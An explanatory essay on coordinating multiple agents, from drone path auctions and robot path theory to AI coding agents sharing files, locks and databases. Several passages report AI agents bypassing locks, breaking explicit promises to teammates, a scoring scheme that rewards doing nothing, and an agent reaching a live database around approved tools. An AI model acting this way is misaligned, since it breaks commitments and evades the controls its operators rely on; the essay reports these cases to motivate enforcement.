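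1. Before looking at the reports, the planner draws a number of random priority orders, such as 100.
2. It plans all the agents' paths in each of these orders, which gives up to 100 collision-free plans.
3. It chooses the plan with the highest total value according to the reports.
4. To set an agent's payment, it checks which of the same plans would be best for everyone else, and charges the agent for the difference.

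Calculating the payments requires no further planning. With 1,000 agents and 100 orders, the planner searches for 100,000 paths, and doubling the number of agents only doubles the number of searches. By contrast, a mechanism that finds the best plan with conflict-based search must solve the whole problem once with all the agents and then again with each agent left out in turn. Friedrich and colleagues also tested this mechanism and a third, which examines every branch of a search through priority rules. Like the first, the third is truthful without finding the best plan, but its running time can still grow exponentially.

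On four standard maps, only the random-order mechanism scaled to large numbers of agents within the time limits of 60 or 90 minutes. Its plans had a higher total value than first-come, first-served plans, which the researchers simulated with a single random order. The size of the difference depended on how widely the agents' values and costs varied. In one test with 1,810 agents, almost all payments were zero or very small, so most agents barely interfered with others.

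The mechanism sacrifices efficiency, because ten agents alone have 3.6 million possible orders and a sample of 100 may contain no good one. It also has no approximation ratio. First come, first served is truthful too, because it ignores reported urgency, but this means it can't give priority to urgent agents.

Other designs give up more. Friedrich and colleagues note that an earlier auction for whole paths scales poorly, and that a faster version of it is no longer truthful. In another design, agents bid for priority each time they meet, but the proof of truthfulness covers only agents that consider just their next move, whereas a real owner cares about the whole trip.

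Their proofs assume that agents report their starts and goals truthfully and that each agent looks after only its own interests. A company with several drones can break the second assumption by coordinating their claims. In the example with A, B and C, the owners of B and C each pay €1 if everyone is truthful. Without B, the best plan would make C wait instead of A, which would cost the others €2 instead of €3, so B's owner pays the difference. The same applies to C. If one company owns both B and C and claims a cost of €4 for each, it pays nothing, because A would have to wait even if only one of them were flying. If A's delay really cost €5, B and C should wait, but the company could make A wait by claiming €6 for each drone, and would again pay nothing. The planner can prevent this by treating the company as a single agent, provided it knows which drones the company owns.

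These mechanisms also need one planner that receives every report and whose plan everyone follows. An airspace service that already approves drone flights could be that planner. Cars on public streets have no such service, and many still have human drivers who don't file their routes with anyone.

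## AI software agents that share files, accounts and other resources

AI software agents often share files, databases and accounts. The closest thing to a collision between them is two agents changing the same item at once, so that one change overwrites the other. In a test from *S-Bus* (2026), four AI agents wrote to one shared entry under the rule that the last write wins, and work was lost without warning in all 20 trials. Database designers have dealt with this problem since the 1970s, and part of their theory is mathematically the same as the theory of robot coordination.

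### From fixed paths to shared resources

*Coordination of Multiple Robots along Given Paths with Bounded Junction Complexity* (Abrahamsen, Geft and colleagues, 2023) studies robots with less freedom than in the standard model. Each robot has a fixed path, can't back up and, in the main version, doesn't block the others after it arrives. The problem is to decide whether all the robots can arrive.

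The problem of robots moving between cells is equivalent to one called sequential resource allocation, in which programs share resources that only one program can use at a time, such as files or printers. Each program needs certain resources in a certain order. It keeps each one until it gets the next, as a robot stays in its cell until the next cell is free. When it finishes, it releases whatever it holds.

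Its difficulty depends on how many paths share a cell. If no cell lies on more than two paths, an algorithm can solve the problem in time proportional to the total length of the paths:

1. Send every robot with a clear path to its goal, and repeat until no robot has one.
2. The remaining robots now block one another in separate loops, because each robot stands in the way of at most one other.
3. Try to move every robot in a loop up to the starting cell of the robot ahead. If this works, they all have clear paths. If it fails for any loop, no plan exists.

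The coordination problem is NP-hard if three paths can share a cell. One robot can then block two others, so loops of robots blocking one another may overlap. Even progress becomes hard to guarantee because, as on one-way roads, an agent that advances too early can't back out.

If robots that have reached their destinations can block others, the problem is NP-hard even when all paths are straight and one-way and at most two paths share a cell. A software agent that finishes its work but never releases a file blocks other agents in the same way.

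### Three agents and three files

A lock reserves a resource for the agent that holds the lock. Locks prevent two agents from changing a file at the same time, but they can cause deadlock. Suppose agent A has to change files 1 and 2 together, B files 2 and 3, and C files 3 and 1. If A locks file 1, B locks file 2 and C locks file 3, each waits for a file that another agent holds, and none of them can finish.

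Ordered locking prevents this by making every agent lock files in ascending order. C must then start with file 1, which A already holds, so C waits without holding anything. B locks file 3 and finishes, then A locks file 2 and finishes, and then C can start.

Locking files in ascending numerical order prevents deadlock for any number of agents and files. The agent that holds the highest-numbered locked file can always continue, because it can only need files with higher numbers, and no agent holds those. But an agent that discovers halfway through that it needs a lower-numbered file has to release its locks and start again.

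The banker's algorithm, which Dijkstra devised in the 1960s, doesn't require a fixed order. Instead, agents declare in advance every file they might need. A central program grants a request only if all the agents could still finish afterwards, one after another, even if each kept all its files until it was done. In the example, it works like this:

1. A asks for file 1 and gets it.
2. B asks for file 2. If B gets it, B could still take file 3 and finish, followed by A and then C. The program grants the request.
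3. C asks for file 3. If C got it, no file would be free and every agent would need one more. The program makes C wait.
4. B asks for file 3, gets it and finishes. A and C follow.

The check is fast because an agent that finishes only frees files, so the program can pick any agent able to finish, assume it does, and repeat. This is the same as step 1 of the algorithm for robots.

The banker's algorithm is also overcautious. Suppose A holds file 1 and will need file 2, while B holds file 2 and will need file 1. If A will release file 1 before it needs file 2, both can finish. The banker's algorithm would never let A and B hold these files at the same time, because it assumes that A might keep file 1 to the end. A coordinator that accounted for early releases could allow more work in parallel, but it would have to solve the NP-hard problem.

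### Working on a copy

Software agents can often undo actions that conflict, whereas robots can't undo a collision. Under optimistic concurrency control, each agent works on a private copy without locking anything. When it finishes, the system checks whether anything the agent read has since changed. If not, the system installs the agent's changes. Otherwise it discards them, and the agent starts again.

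Discarding and restarting a database operation that takes a few milliseconds wastes little work. But as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, an agent based on a language model may think for seconds or minutes between reading a file and changing it. This gives other agents more time to interfere, and a restart wastes more work. Locks also cause longer delays, since an agent that holds one while it thinks keeps other agents waiting.

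### As if the agents had taken turns

The usual standard of correctness for databases is serializability, which means that the result is the same as if the agents had worked one after another in some order. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two agents fail this standard although neither makes a mistake.

Agent A has to find and repair every service in a computer cluster that runs a faulty version of some software. Agent B has to make a test copy of one of those services. A lists the services, B reads which version its service runs and creates the copy, and then A repairs the services on its list. Both agents report success, but the new copy runs the faulty version. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired version, and if B had finished before A started, A would have found the copy and repaired it.

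A sequence of reads and writes is view serializable, a broad form of serializability, if each agent reads the same values as it would have if the agents had taken turns, and the final data also match. Testing whether a given sequence meets this definition is NP-complete, a result that goes back to Papadimitriou's 1979 paper on concurrent database updates.

Databases avoid the hard problem by enforcing a stricter condition, conflict serializability. Whenever two agents use the same item and at least one changes it, the system draws an arrow from the agent that used it first to the other. If the arrows form no loop, the result is serializable. In the cluster, A made its list before B added to the services, so an arrow leads from A to B. B read the version before A changed it, so another arrow leads from B to A. These arrows form a loop, so the system would have to intervene. The action dependency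 graph for robots uses the same quick check for loops.

The stricter condition also rejects some harmless sequences. Suppose A reads a file, B overwrites it, A overwrites it, and then C overwrites it. The result is the same as if A, B and C had worked one at a time in that order, since A read the original and C's version remains. But A read the file before B changed it, and B changed it before A did, so the arrows form a loop and the test rejects the sequence. Like the banker's algorithm, the quick test rules out some safe parallel work to avoid an NP-hard problem.

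Lyu and colleagues compared several methods on ten pairs of office and server-management tasks, designed to make the two agents interfere with each other. They ran each pair ten times per method. The table also shows how long the cluster example took.

| Method | Average speed compared with taking turns | Cluster example | Main problem in the ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 1 | 50.2 s | no parallel work |
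| No coordination | about 1.5 | 31.8 s (wrong result) | only 13% of runs correct |
| Locks | 1.04 | 53.1 s | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 63.7 s | 0.95 restarts per run |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 s | about 5% of runs wrong |

CoAgent, their own system, ranks the agents before they start and lets them all work at once. If an agent changes something that a lower-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the lower-ranked agent, which repairs only the affected part of its work. In the cluster example, B corrected the version in its copy and kept the rest.

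The ranking prevents livelock. Suppose one agent must set x to half of y, and another must set y to half of x. If each reacts to every change by the other, they halve the numbers forever. With a fixed ranking, the higher-ranked agent sets its number once, and the other adjusts and stops.

### Many coding agents on one project

In early 2026, two companies described how they had many AI agents write software together. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Lin, describes experiments at Cursor, which makes a code editor. At first, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock to prevent two agents from claiming the same one. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked, waiting for it reduced the output of twenty agents to about what two or three would have produced without waiting.

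Optimistic control was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which split the project into tasks, and workers, which completed the tasks without having to coordinate with one another. In about a week, the agents wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser.

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a final design in which planners can create other planners for parts of the project, and each worker has its own copy of the code. Most runs peaked at several hundred agents, but an interview published by Willison gives a peak of about 2,000 for the week-long browser run. The system reached about 1,000 code submissions an hour.

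This speed depended on tolerating mistakes. When Cursor required every submission to be free of errors, one small error could hold up the whole project, and many agents got in one another's way trying to fix it. Cursor therefore accepted a small, steady error rate and suggested a final clean-up before release. A robot fleet can't treat collisions this way, because nobody can undo a collision afterwards.

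Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a C compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, without a central planner. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program Git made the second choose another. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. They often changed the same code but usually managed to merge their changes.

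The method failed when the agents tried to compile Linux, because this was one large task that they couldn't divide. They all fixed the same bug and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler compile most of the files, chosen at random, so that each agent could work on bugs in different files. Like widening a bottleneck in a warehouse, this changed how the work was arranged and left the locks as they were.

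Unlike these accounts, *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams with single agents on the same tasks. In 652 programming tasks, two agents each added a feature to the same software, working on separate copies and exchanging messages. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent adding both features. Messages reduced the number of clashing edits but didn't raise the success rate. Some agents broke explicit promises about what they would change.

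### Dining philosophers

Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem is a simple test of deadlock. Philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all of them pick up the fork on their left at the same time, every fork is taken and nobody can eat.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave this task to groups of five agents that all used the same language model and acted simultaneously. Between 25% and 90% of runs ended in deadlock, depending on the model, compared with 13% when agents chose their actions at random. A likely reason is that copies of the same model with the same instructions tend to make the same choice, which can cause deadlock in this task.

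Changing the rules made a large difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks:

| Rules | Runs that ended in deadlock |
|---|---|
| Five agents, no messages | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% |
| Even-numbered agents take the right fork first, odd-numbered agents the left | 0% |
| Ten agents instead of five, no messages | 10% |

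The rule about which fork to take makes deadlock impossible if every agent obeys it, because neighbours with different instructions can't all end up holding the fork on the same side. But the rule was only in the agents' instructions, so nothing forced them to obey it. Although none of the 20 runs deadlocked, the true deadlock rate could still be as high as 16%.

*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) later tested newer models, with agents acting one at a time. Groups of five still deadlocked in 10% of runs with Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2, 30% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53% with GPT-5.4. Agents based on a smaller model, Mistral-Small 24B, deadlocked in only 17% of runs but never ate a meal. They still scored 0.83 on average, almost as high as the best model's 0.87. The scoring gave a full point for avoiding deadlock, so training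 agents on such a score may reward them for doing nothing.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the term "miscoordination" for cases where agents share a goal but fail to act together to achieve it. They expect this problem to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. That is plausible for agents that have time to communicate, but competent agents can still follow incompatible conventions.

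Hammond and colleagues tested how two simulated drivers coordinate when they follow different conventions. They trained one to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, as in India. Together, the two failed to clear the way in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the same model without this training. Ordered locking also depends on a shared convention. Agents can deadlock if some lock files in ascending order and others in descending order, even though either order would work if they all used it.

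### Conflicts that locks miss

Agents that edit different files can still break each other's work, unlike robots in different cells of a well-designed floor, which can't collide. Xia, Wu and Park (2026) give an example in *Passes Alone, Fails Together* of a program that looks up prices. One agent speeds it up by storing recent prices in temporary memory, and has the existing update function clear any stored price that changes. Another agent, which can't see this change, adds a second update function that writes straight to the database without clearing the stored price. Each change works alone, and the two merge without conflict. But after the new function lowers a price from 100 to 80, the program can still return 100.

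Xia and colleagues constructed tasks in which one agent's change altered a function that a second agent's change relied on. The combined program failed in 105 of 108 runs, although each change passed its tests alone. When the second agent received a message describing the first agent's finished change, 82% of runs succeeded. The researchers also tested 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a tool for building websites, and found only one such failure in 834 runs. Human developers had already reviewed and accepted those changes, so this low rate may not apply to unreviewed work by agents. Running all the tests on the combined program can catch these conflicts only if a test covers the broken behaviour.

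Locking whole files doesn't prevent even all the clashes that Git can detect. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined a sample of 715 pairs of proposed changes and found that 47.3% of the clashes involved agents that had edited entirely different files. This can happen when agents start from different versions of the project, because merging their work also brings in older differences between those versions.

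### Actions that agents can't undo

An optimistic system, which lets agents act before checking for conflicts, must be able to undo their actions. CoAgent's tools save whatever they need to reverse an action before they carry it out. For example, a tool copies a database before deleting it. But a sent email can't be undone, and a payment may be impossible to reverse. CoAgent therefore holds back such actions until all higher-ranked agents have finished. As with robots, the system has to check for conflicts before agents take these actions.

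### Agents that appear during the run

A warehouse fleet has a known number of robots, but Cursor's planners create new agents as they work. Ordered locking still prevents deadlock, because agents lock files in a fixed order regardless of how many agents there are. The banker's algorithm can also admit a new agent at any time, because the agent holds no resources yet and can always run last, after the others have released theirs.

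An agent's needs are harder to know in advance, because language-model agents often discover which files they have to change only while they work. If every agent declares that it might need every file, the banker's algorithm lets only one agent at a time hold any files.

Creating new agents can also cause a deadlock that ordered locking doesn't prevent. For example, a planner might lock a file, create a worker to do part of the job and wait for it to finish. If the worker needs the same file, both wait forever. To avoid this, the planner has to release the file or pass its lock to the worker before it starts waiting.

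### Enforcing the rules from outside

All these guarantees assume that agents follow the protocol. Cursor's agents sometimes bypassed the lock, and agents with different owners may have reasons to misstate what they need. It is more reliable for the file system or database to reject any change from an agent that doesn't hold the lock. This works whether the agent forgot the rule, misunderstood it or chose to ignore it.

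The system also has to deal with agents that crash while holding a lock. It can let locks expire after ten minutes, for example, but an agent that was only slow may then try to save its work after another agent has taken over. To block these late changes, the system can give each new lock a higher number and reject any change that comes with an older number.

CoAgent enforces its rules by letting agents act on the shared system only through tools that declare what they read and change. If an agent needs a new tool, a separate agent builds it, and that agent may inspect the system but not change it. However, these controls can't ensure good judgement. In the runs that CoAgent got wrong, the agent received the notification but misjudged whether it mattered.

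Such controls also protect a resource only if agents cannot reach it another way. An agent that has to use approved tools to edit files can still change the company's live database directly if it knows the password.
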